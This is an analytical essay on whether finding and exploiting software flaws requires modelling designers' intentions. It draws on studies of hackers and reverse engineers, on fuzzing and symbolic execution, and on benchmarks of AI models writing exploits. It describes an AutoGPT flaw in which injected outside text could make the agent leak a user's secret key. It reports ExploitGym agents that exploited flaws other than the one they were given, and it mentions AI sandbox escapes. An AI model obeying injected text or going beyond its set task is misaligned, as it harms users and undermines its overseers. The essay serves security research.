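The creative part includes finding new flaws. According to Hamman and Hopkinson, a hacker without it depends on reusing existing attacks, and one without the practical part has little chance of evading detection.

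Hamman and Hopkinson illustrate all three parts with an intruder whom the astronomer Clifford Stoll tracked in the 1980s. The intruder knew Unix well (analytical) and altered logs to avoid being noticed (practical). The intruder also realised that a text editor's mail feature, which delivered messages by moving files between users' directories, would move a file into the system's own directory (creative), and used this to take full control. Hamman and Hopkinson think this probably never occurred to the developers, since nobody has a legitimate reason to send mail to a system folder.

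That explains why the hole was there, but the intruder only had to know where the program would put files, and could have learned that by trying it. Perhaps the idea did come from wondering what the developers had overlooked, but Hamman and Hopkinson don't report how the intruder got it. They base their scheme on famous cases, not on tests of hackers. Sternberg's three abilities need not go together in one person, so we might expect some people to be good at finding flaws but bad at understanding opponents, though Hamman and Hopkinson didn't measure this.

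### What two hours of game theory improved

Hamman, Hopkinson and colleagues (2017) studied the practical part experimentally in *Teaching Game Theory to Improve Adversarial Thinking in Cybersecurity Students*. They tested a group of students before and after teaching them two hours of basic game theory. The students became better at anticipating other people's strategic actions, and the improvement was statistically significant.

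Katz's *Adversarial Thinking* describes one such test, an exercise that came with a longer version of the teaching material, which Katz used in a network security course in spring 2019. A company has an old mainframe that it can't secure. Customer data builds up on the machine from Monday to Friday, and the company clears it every weekend. An insider may copy the data on one of the five days. The student, as a consultant, has 100 hours of log checking to divide among the days, and each hour adds one percentage point to the chance of catching an attack on that day. Catching the insider earns 10 points, while missing an attack costs 1 point on Monday, 2 on Tuesday and so on up to 5 on Friday.

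The score depends on what real people do. In advance, 33 computer science undergraduates had played the insider. Of these, 36% attacked on Tuesday, 46% on Wednesday and 18% on Thursday, and nobody chose Monday or Friday. The student's score is

Σ *aᵢ* [10*dᵢ* − *vᵢ*(1 − *dᵢ*)]

where *aᵢ* is the share of insiders who attacked on day *i*, *dᵢ* is the share of the hours that the student puts there and *vᵢ* is the cost of a miss. The result is then rescaled to run from 0 to 100. Some possible plans do as follows under this formula:

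| Plan | Score | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 hours on Wednesday | 3.16 | 100 |
| 20 hours on each day | −0.26 | 42.9 |
| 7, 14, 21, 27 and 31 hours, from Monday to Friday | −0.28 | 42.5 |
| All 100 hours on Friday | −2.82 | 0 |

The third plan is the cautious game-theoretic one. It gives almost the same average result whichever day the insider picks, so an insider who knew the plan could gain nothing from it. Yet it does slightly worse than dividing the hours equally, because scoring well depends on guessing how far 33 particular undergraduates thought ahead. They seem to have reasoned that the company would guard the most valuable day, and then gone only a step or two further.

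The exercise draws almost entirely on knowledge of an opponent, and its scenario contains no code. Someone could excel at it and be unable to find a flaw in any program. Katz reports that 16 of 19 students improved (p = 0.001), but practice may account for some of the gain, because the students did the same exercise twice and Katz mentions no comparison class.

The students seem to have felt that they were learning a different kind of skill. In comments collected by Hamman and Hopkinson (2017) in *NSA Cyber Curriculum Development Initiative*, one student said that the rest of the class had mostly been about the technical perspective. Another liked thinking about how the opponent would react, instead of assuming the opponent was "a complete idiot".

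The creative part may be harder to teach. For *Improving Cybersecurity Education* (2015), Hamman, Markham and colleagues interviewed 30 students from one class before the game theory teaching. The students did not see themselves as likely to work outside expected parameters, and they wanted to know the parameters of the interview questions before answering. Two hours on game theory would not obviously change that. Schneier speculates that a security mindset is far harder to teach than a specialism like cryptography. *Invitation to Cybersecurity*, a textbook that uses the same three parts, similarly describes unconventional perspectives as "more likely to be caught than taught", but says people can learn strategic thinking relatively easily. If both are right, noticing flaws and outguessing opponents are different skills, since they respond so differently to teaching. However, the only evidence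 that noticing flaws is hard to teach is teachers' experience.

### Reverse engineers at work

Studies of practitioners give more direct evidence about the search for flaws. A reverse engineer works out what a program does from its compiled form, usually without the source code, internal documentation or anyone to ask. In *An Observational Investigation of Reverse Engineers' Processes*, Votipka, Rabin and colleagues (2019) observed 16 reverse engineers, of whom eleven looked for vulnerabilities, four analysed malware and one did both. Each participant chose a program they had recently reverse engineered and repeated the analysis on a shared screen, while an interviewer with six years' reverse engineering experience asked about their decisions. Sessions averaged 70 minutes.

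The same researchers had earlier interviewed 25 hackers and software testers about how they find vulnerabilities. Hackers and testers followed similar processes, and the main reported difference was how many kinds of vulnerability they had experience with.

Votipka and colleagues found that the 16 reverse engineers they studied worked in three phases. The engineers first got an overview of the program, which 15 of them did by listing the text in it and the system functions it calls. They then scanned the promising parts for familiar patterns in the text and function calls, as well as in numerical constants (11 participants), variable names (11) and the structure of branches and loops (13). Finally, they tested specific guesses, usually by running the program under controlled conditions (13). They repeated the last two phases until they had an answer.

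One participant's search shows that this work can be done without considering what a program's designer had in mind. The participant wanted to know whether a program could be made to read a piece of memory before anything had been written there. Of the four routes through the relevant function, two wrote to the memory and two returned an error code, after which the program would stop before reaching the read. So the answer was no. The participant did rely on the standard that a program should not read memory it has never filled, but that standard applies to practically every program.

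Other searches did require some idea of what the program was for. One participant was reading a function in a practice program that counted from 0 to 51 and used a variable called "hold". The participant recognised a deck of cards and then a poker game, and stopped reading because the function's job was now clear. This required knowledge of the human world, in this case card games, but hardly any of the programmer's psychology. The participant worked out what the program was for, which is specification knowledge, from the program itself.

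Malware authors are opponents who expect analysts to examine their code, so they scramble it and add checks that detect analysis tools. "Somewhat to our surprise", Votipka and colleagues write, malware analysts generally used the same process and methods as people studying ordinary commercial programs. The two groups differed in details such as which system functions they looked at first. If reverse engineering were mainly a contest between minds, one might expect larger differences. One analyst dealt with a check for analysis tools by altering the program so that the check always returned the same result. The malware's author had anticipated an analyst but could not respond once the program was finished.

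### What they said about programmers

The participants did sometimes reason about the people who wrote the code. In the clearest cases, they either stated an assumption about those people or implied one by what they did.

| What the participant was looking at | Assumption about people | What the participant did with it |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstructed code that seemed to contain an endless loop | When programming, "no one does anything all that odd" | Blamed the tool that had reconstructed the code |
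| iPhone apps | Developers tend to misuse certain system functions | Worked through a list of those functions in order of priority |
| Checks that developers had added after Google researchers reported flaws | The repair may be incomplete | Read the checks line by line, looking for a way past them |
| A pop-up about the limits of a free version | Programmers put the licence check near the message | Searched the program for the text of the message |
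| Router software comparing one number with several others | Manufacturers write one program for many products | Took the numbers for product codes |
| Malware calling a function that looks up other functions | The author wants to hide suspicious calls | Suspected a second, hidden list of calls |

All six remarks contain designer knowledge, but most of it is limited to conventions that programmers in general follow. Only the malware example attributes a motive to an individual author, and only the Google example involves one group of developers responding to a known event.

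In each case the participant used an assumption to decide where to look or how to read something, and the code then confirmed it or did not. The participant in the Google example had the most background information, including who had found the earlier flaws and what the developers were trying to protect, but still ended up closely reading a small number of checks. The endless loop is perhaps the best argument for the other side, because the participant trusted a belief about programmers over what the screen showed. But reverse engineers can resolve that kind of doubt by comparing the reconstructed code with the raw instructions, and five participants said they verify results in such situations.

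We can't conclude much from the small number of these remarks. The interviewer asked about decisions, hypotheses, methods and recognisable patterns, but did not routinely ask what the programmer might have been thinking. Votipka and colleagues also warn that experts forget or don't notice parts of what they do, and that a participant who fails to mention an idea may still agree with it. An expert who glances at a function and feels that something is off may be drawing on years of experience of how programmers behave, without being able to say so.

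The premise, however, is that representing an intention is necessary, so one clear success without doing so would refute it. Codenomicon's fuzz tester arguably provided one when it found Heartbleed. Interviews can't show that representing an intention is necessary, because people use whatever saves them time. Even if all 16 participants had talked constantly about programmers, that would have shown only that the habit is useful to people, who have a lot of practice thinking about each other.

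### Where hackers go wrong

Mistakes also show what a task demands. If hacking depended heavily on judging people, hackers should often fail by misjudging them. In *Watching over the shoulder of a professional*, Ford, Soneji and colleagues (2024) studied 30 YouTube recordings of 11 hackers solving security puzzles they had not seen before. Each puzzle was a small program with a deliberate flaw to find and exploit. In 35.6 hours of relevant footage, the researchers identified 117 mistakes and seven technical problems that were nobody's fault.

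| Type of mistake | Number | Typical example |
|---|---|---|
| Implementation | 50 | Miscalculating where something sits in memory |
| Programming and miscellaneous | 41 | Using a variable before defining it, or mistyping a command |
| Strategy | 14 | Choosing a technique that doesn't suit the flaw |
| Tooling | 12 | Giving an analysis tool the wrong instruction |

None of the four types of mistake involves misjudging a person. Even "strategy" here has nothing to do with an opponent. In one case, a hacker tried a technique that only works if the program's stack cookie stays the same between runs, but the cookie changed. Mistakes about memory in the exploit-writing stage took the most time, accounting for 24% of all the hacking time.

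Mistakes and technical problems took up an average of 40% of the time in the recordings, and 75% in the worst case. That average is probably too high for hacking in general, because the researchers selected only videos that contained at least one mistake. They also note that the puzzles were beginner to intermediate level and that talking to an audience may have changed how people worked.

The study has a bigger limitation as evidence about how much hackers rely on understanding other people. Its puzzles had no defender, so players could not have misjudged one. They did have a designer, who put the flaws there for people to find, and players could reasonably ask what the designer had in mind. That question doesn't help with ordinary software, because its developers did not plan a solution. The study is therefore good evidence that finding and exploiting a flaw is technically demanding even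 when you know one exists. It doesn't show how much experts gain from knowing about developers when choosing where to look in a large commercial product.

### Blind spots: the psychology or the pattern

The same recordings also show hackers writing faulty code. An exploit is usually a short program, and the hackers forgot things while writing theirs, much as developers do. One left out a line, noticed, and predicted that it was "gonna happen a lot". Another said, after nearly three hours on the same problem, that the stupid mistakes were starting. Ford and colleagues found that the most prominent causes were lapses of memory, not knowing the right approach and lack of attention, which together accounted for 23% of the mistakes. They compare the trouble with memory calculations to the difficulties students have when learning to program.

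These hackers knew what a programming error can do, since they were exploiting one, but they still made their own. Robin Seggelmann similarly left out a check that his own standard required. A blind spot here is something a person fails to consider while working, whether or not they know about it. Some blind spots concern what to expect from others, as with the editor that delivered mail to a system folder. *On Seeing Through and Unseeing* suggests that people have these blind spots because they check that everything they expect to work does work, and forget to ask whether anything else works too. For example, Wheeler points out that developers test mostly with correct input.

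There is good reason to think that flaws follow partly from how people think, but an attacker doesn't need to understand that thinking to find them. Programmers' blind spots leave patterns of bugs, such as missing checks on lengths supplied from outside the program, and anyone can learn these patterns without knowing what causes them. The participant with the list of iPhone functions could give it to someone who had never met a programmer, and it would work just as well.

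Experts seem to acquire much of their skill in this form. Votipka and colleagues compare reverse engineers with firefighters and military officers, who, according to research on decision-making, recognise a situation as similar to earlier ones and act on that. Fifteen of the 16 reverse engineers formed hypotheses about a program or its possible vulnerabilities by noticing a similarity with something they had seen before. When experience didn't help, they used simple rules, such as starting with the largest functions, or observed what the program did, rather than considering the programmer's state of mind.

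Understanding psychology probably helps an attacker most when a programming language or type of device is so new that nobody has a list of its typical bugs. An attacker who knows that people neglect the cases they don't expect can make a decent guess at what those bugs will be. Even then the advantage may be modest, because someone who has seen the same omission in ten older languages can make the same guess without a theory of why it happens. It is also hard to say when a pattern of bugs becomes general enough to count as psychology. For most purposes, an attacker could use either "programmers forget to check lengths," which is about people, or "programs often lack length checks," which is about code.

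## Machines that find and exploit flaws: what they need to know

Search tools are in one way a better test of premise 2 than people are, because anyone can read a tool's code to see whether it represents what a designer intended, while we can't be sure what a human expert was thinking. The older tools clearly don't represent the designer's intentions. Language models are harder to judge because they learned from an enormous amount of text by and about people.

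### Fuzzing: random changes with feedback

Take a toy program with a table of 100 cells, numbered 0 to 99. It accepts two whole numbers between 0 and 65,535, a code *c* and a position *p*, and does the following:

1. If 3*c* + 1 is not 22,174, stop.
2. If *p* is greater than 100, stop.
3. Write a 1 into cell *p*.

Step 2 mistakenly accepts 100, but the table ends at 99. When *c* = 7,391 and *p* = 100, the program writes just past the end of the table.

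The crudest fuzzer would send random pairs of numbers. Only one pair in 65,536², or about 4.3 billion, triggers the flaw. Most modern fuzzers use feedback instead:

1. Put a few valid inputs in a pool.
2. Take one and change it at random.
3. Run the program on the result and record which parts of the code ran.
4. If the input reached code that no earlier input had reached, add it to the pool.
5. If the program crashed, save the input for a report.
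6. Go back to step 2.

An input with the right code gets past the toy program's first check, so the fuzzer keeps it and varies it further. The fuzzer can now look for the right position without guessing the code again, which cuts the work from billions of tries to a few hundred thousand.

A program may not crash when it writes one memory cell too far, so testers usually add a memory checker that stops it at the first access outside the memory it is allowed to use.

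The fuzzer uses some system knowledge, namely which code ran, and the checker adds one rule, which is a very general kind of specification knowledge. The people who wrote the checker knew that programmers make memory errors, but it would work just as well on a program that a machine had generated at random, which has no designer to model.

Fuzzers do contain some designer knowledge. The widely used fuzzer AFL has a list of numbers that it tries more often, including 0, −1 and several common table sizes, because programmers often get boundaries wrong by one. The list includes 100, so AFL would probably find the second half of the toy flaw quickly. Using the list takes no knowledge of programmers, as with the reverse engineer's list of iPhone functions.

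Heartbleed is a mixed example. Codenomicon's engineers found it while improving a feature of their tester that looks for failures such as leaked data, and the tester had the rules of the protocols it tested built in. However, Böck showed in *How Heartbleed could've been found* (2015) that the fuzzer AFL, combined with a memory checker, could find the flaw within hours. Böck had hindsight and had to write a small program to feed the fuzzer's data into OpenSSL, but the fuzzer had no built-in information about what a heartbeat was for.

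### Symbolic execution: solving for the input

Symbolic execution replaces guessing with algebra. It treats the inputs as unknowns and works out which values would lead to a violation. On the toy program it goes like this:

1. Leave *c* and *p* as symbols and follow the program line by line.
2. At the first check, split into two cases. One stops, and the other continues with the condition 3*c* + 1 = 22,174.
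3. At the second check, split again. The case that continues adds the condition *p* ≤ 100.
4. At the write, add the condition for breaking the memory rule, *p* > 99.
5. Give all three conditions to a solver, a program that either finds values that satisfy them or shows that there are none.

The solver returns *c* = 7,391 and *p* = 100. If step 2 of the toy program had been correct, the solver would have shown that no input can break the rule on this path, which a fuzzer can never show. Votipka and colleagues observed one reverse engineer do much the same by hand when checking the four routes through a function.

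Symbolic execution struggles when a program has too many paths. Each independent check can double the number of paths, so 40 checks can produce more than a trillion, and loops add more. Some conditions are also too hard for any solver, such as those involving cryptographic functions designed to be irreversible. Practical systems therefore often combine symbolic execution with fuzzing. The fuzzer explores the program with little computation until it gets stuck at a check like 3*c* + 1 = 22,174, and then symbolic execution finds an input that passes the check.

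### Two DARPA contests

The US military's research agency, DARPA, tested how far such methods could go without people. In August 2016, seven machines competed in Las Vegas in the final of its Cyber Grand Challenge. They were given programs they had never seen, without the source code, and had to find flaws, repair their own copies and prove they could exploit their rivals' copies. The programs ran on a very simple operating system that DARPA had built for the contest. ForAllSecure's machine, Mayhem, combined fuzzing and symbolic execution to win the $2 million first prize. It then played against human teams at the DEF CON hacking conference and came last.

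The contest did include opponents. A repair could slow a program down and lose the team points, and rivals could study the repaired copy, so each machine needed a policy for when to repair a program. But the teams wrote those policies beforehand, and the part of the machine that found flaws did not depend on them.

For DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025, the organisers planted flaws in real open-source software. The seven finalists' systems, which had access to the source code, found 54 of the planted flaws and repaired 43. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. By then, the teams were using language models alongside older tools, for instance to suggest inputs or write repairs, and fuzzers to confirm that suspected flaws were real. The 18 unplanted flaws are the more interesting result here, because the organisers meant the planted ones to be found, and a system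 might gain something from guessing where they would put them.

### What the older tools miss

Fuzzers and symbolic execution miss flaws for different reasons, and only some of these have to do with what anybody intended.

| Flaw | Why the tools miss it | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| A memory error that needs a very unusual input | The fuzzer never produces the input, and there are too many paths to solve | More computing, or a reason to try that input |
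| A logic error | The program does nothing illegal with its memory, so no alarm goes off | A statement of the rule it breaks |
| Broken trust between components | Each component works correctly by itself | A rule for the whole system, and a record of where data travels |

*AgentXploit* (Liang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), a study of automated security audits, gives a good example of broken trust in an old version of AutoGPT, a program that lets a language model carry out tasks on a computer. One function downloads code from a web address that the model supplies. For convenience, it adds the user's GitHub name and secret key to the address. Another function checks the address but accepts any secure site, so outside text that influences the model could cause AutoGPT to send the key to a stranger. This can happen without a memory error, while the download works as it should.

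To recognise this as a flaw, you need to know that a user's key should go only to the service it belongs to, which is specification knowledge. You don't need to know whether the programmer forgot about other sites, assumed the model would never name one, or was in a hurry.

Older tools can find logic errors if someone gives them the rule the program should follow. A tester can add a check that crashes the program when it breaks the rule, so the fuzzer treats the logic error like any other crash. A tester can also run two implementations of the same standard on the same input and look for differences. (Durumeric and colleagues' survey for Heartbleed used the standard in a similar way.) A human still has to supply the rule or the second implementation, and may have to think about what users want. Premise 2 is therefore half right about these flaws, because somebody has to represent how the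 system should behave but need not represent what its builder was thinking.

### Language models and old flaws

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose language model that it withheld from general release mainly because of its hacking ability. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple test procedure. The researchers put a program and its source code on an isolated machine and gave the model a one-paragraph prompt asking it to find a vulnerability. The model read the code, guessed where a flaw might be, and ran the program to check. To divide up the work, the researchers first had the model rate every file from 1 to 5 for how likely it was to contain interesting flaws. A file that only defined constants got a 1, and one that processed raw data from the internet might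 get a 5. The ratings in these examples depend on what the code is exposed to, not who wrote it.

One of the flaws was in FFmpeg, a library that many video services use. A frame of video consists of numbered slices, and FFmpeg keeps a table of which slice each part of the picture belongs to. It uses the number 65,535 to mean "no slice". Ordinary frames have only a handful of slices, but in a frame with 65,536 of them, one slice is numbered 65,535. FFmpeg then treats a place outside the picture as part of that slice and writes where it shouldn't. Carlini and colleagues do not consider the flaw critical. But fuzzers and human reviewers had missed it for 16 years, even though FFmpeg is among the most heavily tested software in the world.

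This is a memory error, so a checker would have caught it if any fuzzer had produced a frame with enough slices. The model had a reason to try one, which can be found in the code itself. The table holds 16-bit numbers while the slice counter has 32 bits, and anyone who compares the two can see that the counter may reach a value with a special meaning. Seeing this does not require designer knowledge, such as how many slices the programmer imagined. There may never have been a single person whose false belief explains the flaw, since the special value dates from 2003 and became a vulnerability when someone reorganised the code in 2010.

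Another case suggests that beliefs about people can hinder the search for flaws. Mythos Preview found a fairly simple, 17-year-old flaw in the operating system FreeBSD that gives an attacker full control of some servers, and then wrote a working exploit without further help. Carlini and colleagues remark that models can search even the files that a human would skip in the belief that "obviously someone would have checked that before". In this case, that belief about other people was false. A searcher able to read everything has less need for theories about where programmers and reviewers make mistakes.

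The biggest change from earlier models was in writing exploits. Anthropic's previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found flaws in the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine, which runs programs embedded in web pages, but it turned them into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so 181 times and gained partial control in 29 more attempts. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes the test, which used 50 groups of crashes, five trials for each, and a secret that the model could copy only by running its own code. The tests left out the browser's sandbox, which normally contains the damage.

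Almost all of the 181 successes relied on the same two flaws, which Mythos Preview kept picking out whichever crash it started from. When Anthropic removed the crashes caused by those two flaws, the model still did better than the older models, and it used four different flaws in all. The task was mostly to judge which crashes were useful and then build on them. This requires a lot of system knowledge, but it does not seem to require a theory of how Firefox's programmers think.

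### Where the skill came from

Carlini and colleagues write that they "did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to have these capabilities". They attribute the capabilities to general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy. They add that the same improvements make the model better at repairing flaws.

This fits the view that hacking is ordinary technical skill applied to an unusual end, but it is weaker evidence than it sounds. A model can learn about hacking from its general training text without anyone intending to teach it, and Carlini and colleagues credit language models with "encyclopedic knowledge of prior bugs". The statement also does not show whether the ability comes from programming skill or from an understanding of people, since the general training text contains plenty about both.

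Their account of logic errors is more informative. They report that Mythos Preview reliably distinguishes what code is supposed to do from what it does. For example, it can identify that a login function should admit only authorised users, even when the code lets others in. It has found several ways to log in to web applications without a password or to gain an administrator's powers in them. So the model has the rule that a fuzzer lacks. It probably learned such rules from text that people wrote, but almost every login function has the same purpose, so it can apply the rule to a new one without considering the author.

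Reports of logic errors are harder to check than reports of memory errors, because no tool can confirm them the way a memory checker confirms memory errors. When the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 searched Firefox for memory errors, Anthropic reported 112, and all of them were genuine. To check a report that a program breaks an unwritten rule, someone has to decide whether the rule applies.

### ExploitGym: from a known flaw to a working attack

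Firefox is one program, and two flaws dominated the results. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tests exploit development much more widely, using 898 real, known vulnerabilities: 520 in ordinary programs from 161 projects, 185 in V8 (the JavaScript engine of the Chrome browser) and 193 in the kernel, or core, of the Linux operating system. An AI agent (a language model given tools and allowed to work through many steps) receives the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. It has two hours to use these to achieve arbitrary code execution on a test machine.

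An attack counts as successful if the agent obtains a secret on the test machine that only unauthorised code can read. Wang and colleagues then used a second AI agent to judge whether the first had exploited the supplied flaw. Human experts also judged a sample of 58 attempts. One judging agent's verdicts matched theirs in all 58, and another's matched in 56.

| Model | Obtained the secret | Through the supplied flaw | Through another flaw | Supplied flaw, with standard mitigations |
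|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 226 | 157 | 69 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 210 | 120 | 90 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65 | 54 | 11 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 15 | 21 | 0 |

The first three columns of numbers come from tests with the mitigations switched off. For the last column, the researchers repeated the successful tasks with mitigations such as randomised memory layouts switched on.

Wang and colleagues attribute the difficulty entirely to how machines work. The agent must work out how memory is arranged while the program runs, and build small unauthorised effects into larger ones. The Linux kernel is hardest because many processes share its memory, some flaws depend on timing that the attacker can't fully control, and a crash gives little feedback. Some models also gave up early because they judged a flaw unexploitable. Cloudflare's engineers made much the same mistake about the Heartbleed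 keys.

The fourth column shows that finding and exploiting are not as separate as the definitions suggest. Mythos Preview used a flaw other than the one supplied in 69 of its 226 captures, and GPT-5.5 did so in 90 of 210. Usually the agent noticed a more useful flaw close to the one it was studying. In a few cases it decided that the supplied flaw was hopeless and looked elsewhere, sometimes by running its own fuzzer. Wang and colleagues point out that agents may already know about flaws in old versions of software, so some of the captures may be less impressive than they seem.

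None of this requires the agent to understand whoever set the task. The researchers intended the agents to use the supplied flaw, but in these runs the agents got their result another way.

Knowledge of people might matter for mitigations, because some of them depend on an attacker's limited patience. Some, such as randomised memory layouts, are real barriers, but others only make the work tedious. Carlini and colleagues expect the tedious kind to become much weaker, because an AI model can work through the steps at little cost. Defenders who relied on tedium understood human attackers accurately, but their assumptions no longer hold for all attackers.

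Experts can misjudge machines in the same way. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), the security researcher Seunghyun Lee describes a plan for exploiting a V8 flaw. Lee and another expert had once discussed the plan and quickly dismissed it as too complex. Mythos Preview carried it out, although no public description of the technique existed for that flaw.

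### Finding and exploiting improve at different rates

If finding and exploiting flaws required the same knowledge, you might expect models to improve at both together. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, compared the two for Mythos Preview. It estimated that the model was about seven months ahead of the previous trend on a combination of about fifteen tests, most of which measure exploitation, though the 90% interval is wide, from 3 to 13 months.

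The evidence on finding flaws is less clear. Serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 large organisations rose to 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May, just after selected companies got access to Mythos Preview. But Anthropic had also committed up to $100 million of free model use to the effort, so the increase may partly reflect more searching. In curl, a very heavily checked piece of software, the maintainers confirmed only one minor vulnerability from the model's reports, and four others were false alarms. Epoch AI concludes that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's advantage may lie more in raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws are serious.

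One would expect that pattern if exploiting flaws is more purely technical than finding them and depends on long, precise reasoning about a running machine. The pattern does not show that finding flaws depends on knowing people, because finding may have had less room to improve, at least in software that others had already searched.

Newer models have done much better. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a success rate of 42.4% on ExploitGym for the model of that name, released in September 2026. Mythos Preview scored 17.5% in Wang and colleagues' test, but that test stopped after two hours and OpenAI's had no such limit. The benchmark's designers told Epoch AI that perhaps only 60% to 70% of the flaws allow code execution, which would mean that GPT-6 Astra succeeded on roughly two thirds of those.

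GPT-6 Astra also scored 100% on ExploitBench, a set of 41 V8 flaws. Mythos Preview had achieved arbitrary code execution on 21 of them. However, GPT-6 Astra's rate was 39.0% on 20 flaws from June to August 2026. Memory of published exploits may explain part of the gap, although OpenAI notes that some of the newer flaws may not be exploitable under the test conditions. Recall complicates the question of whether hacking depends on technical knowledge or knowledge of an opponent, because a model that remembers an exploit doesn't need to understand the machine or its designer.

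Tests on software without planted flaws or known routes reduce this problem. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company compares it with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on real software and hardware. Success rose from 14% to 63% on easy challenges and from 17% to 39% on hard ones, while neither model solved any in the top category. Anthropic also reported better vulnerability discovery for Claude Mythos 5.2 in November, according to Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*. (GPT-6.2 Astra has meanwhile completed a simulated network attack in all 12 attempts, as Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports, but that is a matter of intrusion planning.)

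### Code with the human clues removed

We can't tell from a high score whether a model relies on the names and comments in the code. These contain a good deal of information about what the programmer intended. The name "check_owner" indicates what a function should do, and a comment such as "this can never be negative" states an assumption that an attacker can test. A useful experiment is therefore to remove these clues without changing the program's behaviour and see whether the model performs worse.

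Liang and colleagues did this with 20 of the 72 vulnerabilities in their collection, all from programs that use language models as agents. They renamed functions, classes and local variables, deleted the comments and built-in documentation, and moved the relevant file. They then made sure the altered program still ran and the known exploit still worked. Their system searched each version three times for the route outside data could take to a sensitive operation.

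| Result in 60 pairs of searches | Number |
|---|---|
| Found the route in both versions | 39 |
| Found it only with the clues | 4 |
| Found it only without them | 2 |
| Found it in neither | 15 |

The success rate fell from 71.7% to 68.3%, a difference of two searches, which chance could easily produce. But with so few cases, the experiment can't rule out a real loss of around ten percentage points, and the 60 pairs are only 20 tasks, each repeated three times. Liang and colleagues claim only "limited dependence" on these clues in this set of tasks, and they did not test more drastic restructuring.

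The alterations also left some clues in place. The programs still called the same outside libraries, presumably by the same names. Programs of this kind usually also contain written instructions for a language model, and changing those could have changed the programs' behaviour. A model could probably still infer a program's purpose from these clues, much as the reverse engineer in the previous section recognised a poker game from a count of 52.

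Older models did much worse at this. Ullah, Han and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Cannot Reliably Identify and Reason About Security Vulnerabilities (Yet?)*, found that changing the names of functions or variables could lead the models of the time, such as GPT-4, to wrong answers in 26% of cases. Probably the models were reacting to words that often appear near flawed or safe code, rather than showing an understanding of programmers, and newer models rely less on those words because they understand the code better.

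Work on compiled programs supports the same conclusion. Compilation removes the comments, and developers often "strip" the result, which removes most of the names too. Carlini and colleagues had Mythos Preview reconstruct plausible source code from stripped programs and then search it for flaws, with the original program available for checking. It found flaws in closed-source browsers and operating systems. On SRE-Bench, which tests whether a model can work out a program's core logic without its source code, GPT-6 Astra solved 88.0% of the tasks on the first attempt and 99.2% within four. These results show that a model can do a lot without the names, but not how much the names would have helped, because there was no matching test on the same programs with the names left in.

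These experiments all remove human clues from the program, but not the model's own knowledge of people. A model that sees an unnamed function without a length check may still draw on thousands of discussions of why programmers forget such checks. Liang and colleagues' other results are weak evidence that knowledge of people isn't the main constraint. Their system solved 59.3% of its tasks from start to finish, while OpenAI's coding agent Codex solved 46.3% with a similar amount of computing. Both used the same underlying model, so they had the same knowledge of people to draw on. One difference was that Liang and colleagues' system kept a running record of where outside data could travel. In the AutoGPT case, Codex opened the file containing the flaw and went on to the next file without making the connection.

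### The elliptic-curve seeds

People sometimes openly base a search on a belief about one particular person. One well-known search concerned numbers in a cryptographic standard rather than a flaw in a program, but the searchers faced a similar choice about what to study.

Elliptic-curve cryptography, which protects much of the internet's traffic, depends on public constants. Whoever chooses them might pick a set with a weakness that nobody else knows about. The US standards therefore calculate certain constants from "seed" numbers with a hash function, which nobody can feasibly reverse. But the National Security Agency (NSA) supplied the seeds for a standard adopted in 2000 and did not explain where they came from. Some people suspected that it had tried one seed after another until it got constants it could exploit.

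An NSA employee had recalled that the seeds came from a joke phrase, so people tried to find it. In 2023 the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda announced a bounty for the phrase.

The joke phrase may not strictly count as designer knowledge, because it was testimony about something a person had done, and such recollections can be mistaken. But the search based on it was about as close to modelling a designer as technical work gets. The searchers had to ask what someone at the NSA in the 1990s would have found funny and how that person would have spelled and punctuated it.

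A search for numbers of unknown origin can also start from a much more general assumption. Programmers very often start random number generators from the computer's clock, so a searcher could run common generators from every plausible starting time and check whether the numbers appear. This relies on a generalisation about programmers, though it can be restated as a fact about software, as with missing length checks. Unlike the joke, it doesn't depend on anyone's memory of a particular individual, and it limits the search. If the clock counts whole seconds, ten years contain about 315 million possible starting points, which a computer can go through quickly, while there is no obvious limit to the phrases somebody might have found amusing.

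Either assumption can be wrong. An attacker who tries generators will fail if somebody made the numbers from a phrase, and the reverse is also true. When a person freely chose the secret, as with most passwords, facts about that person or about people in general may be the only practical way to find it. Even with passwords, attackers mostly don't think about the individual and start with lists of passwords that other people have used.

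## Intrusion planning: when the defender can respond

A guessed password usually gets an attacker into one account, but what they want is often elsewhere in the organisation. Getting there takes an intrusion, which may last days or weeks, whereas an exploit can run in under a second. An exploit's author can also practise for months on a private copy of the program without anybody knowing. An intrusion depends on facts about one particular organisation, such as which machines hold the valuable data, who may log in to them, and whether anyone reads the alerts. The attacker cannot get a copy of the organisation to practise on, so they have to learn most of this by exploring the real one, where somebody may notice.

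In the Heartbleed intrusion that Mandiant investigated, the attacker's request stayed just as effective when repeated, but each repetition gave the defenders another chance to notice it.

Defenders like these are the reason to class intrusion planning as strategic knowledge. But most of the individual steps are technical, and how much an attacker needs to know about the defenders depends on whether they respond.

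### What each stage requires

Security people call the stages of an intrusion the "kill chain", a military term that the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin applied to hacking in 2011. The idea was that a defender can stop an attack by blocking any one stage. Versions of the list differ slightly. The seven stages below come from *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), a report by the US consultancy Booz Allen. The three columns on knowledge are not from that report.

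| Stage | System knowledge | Knowledge of staff | Opponent knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance: gathering information | Which machines and programs the target runs | Who works there and what they do | What kind of probing attracts attention |
| Initial access: getting in | Flaws in whatever faces the internet | What would persuade an employee to help | Whether the employee would report it |
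| Foothold: making the access last | What survives a restart | Little | What the defenders check regularly |
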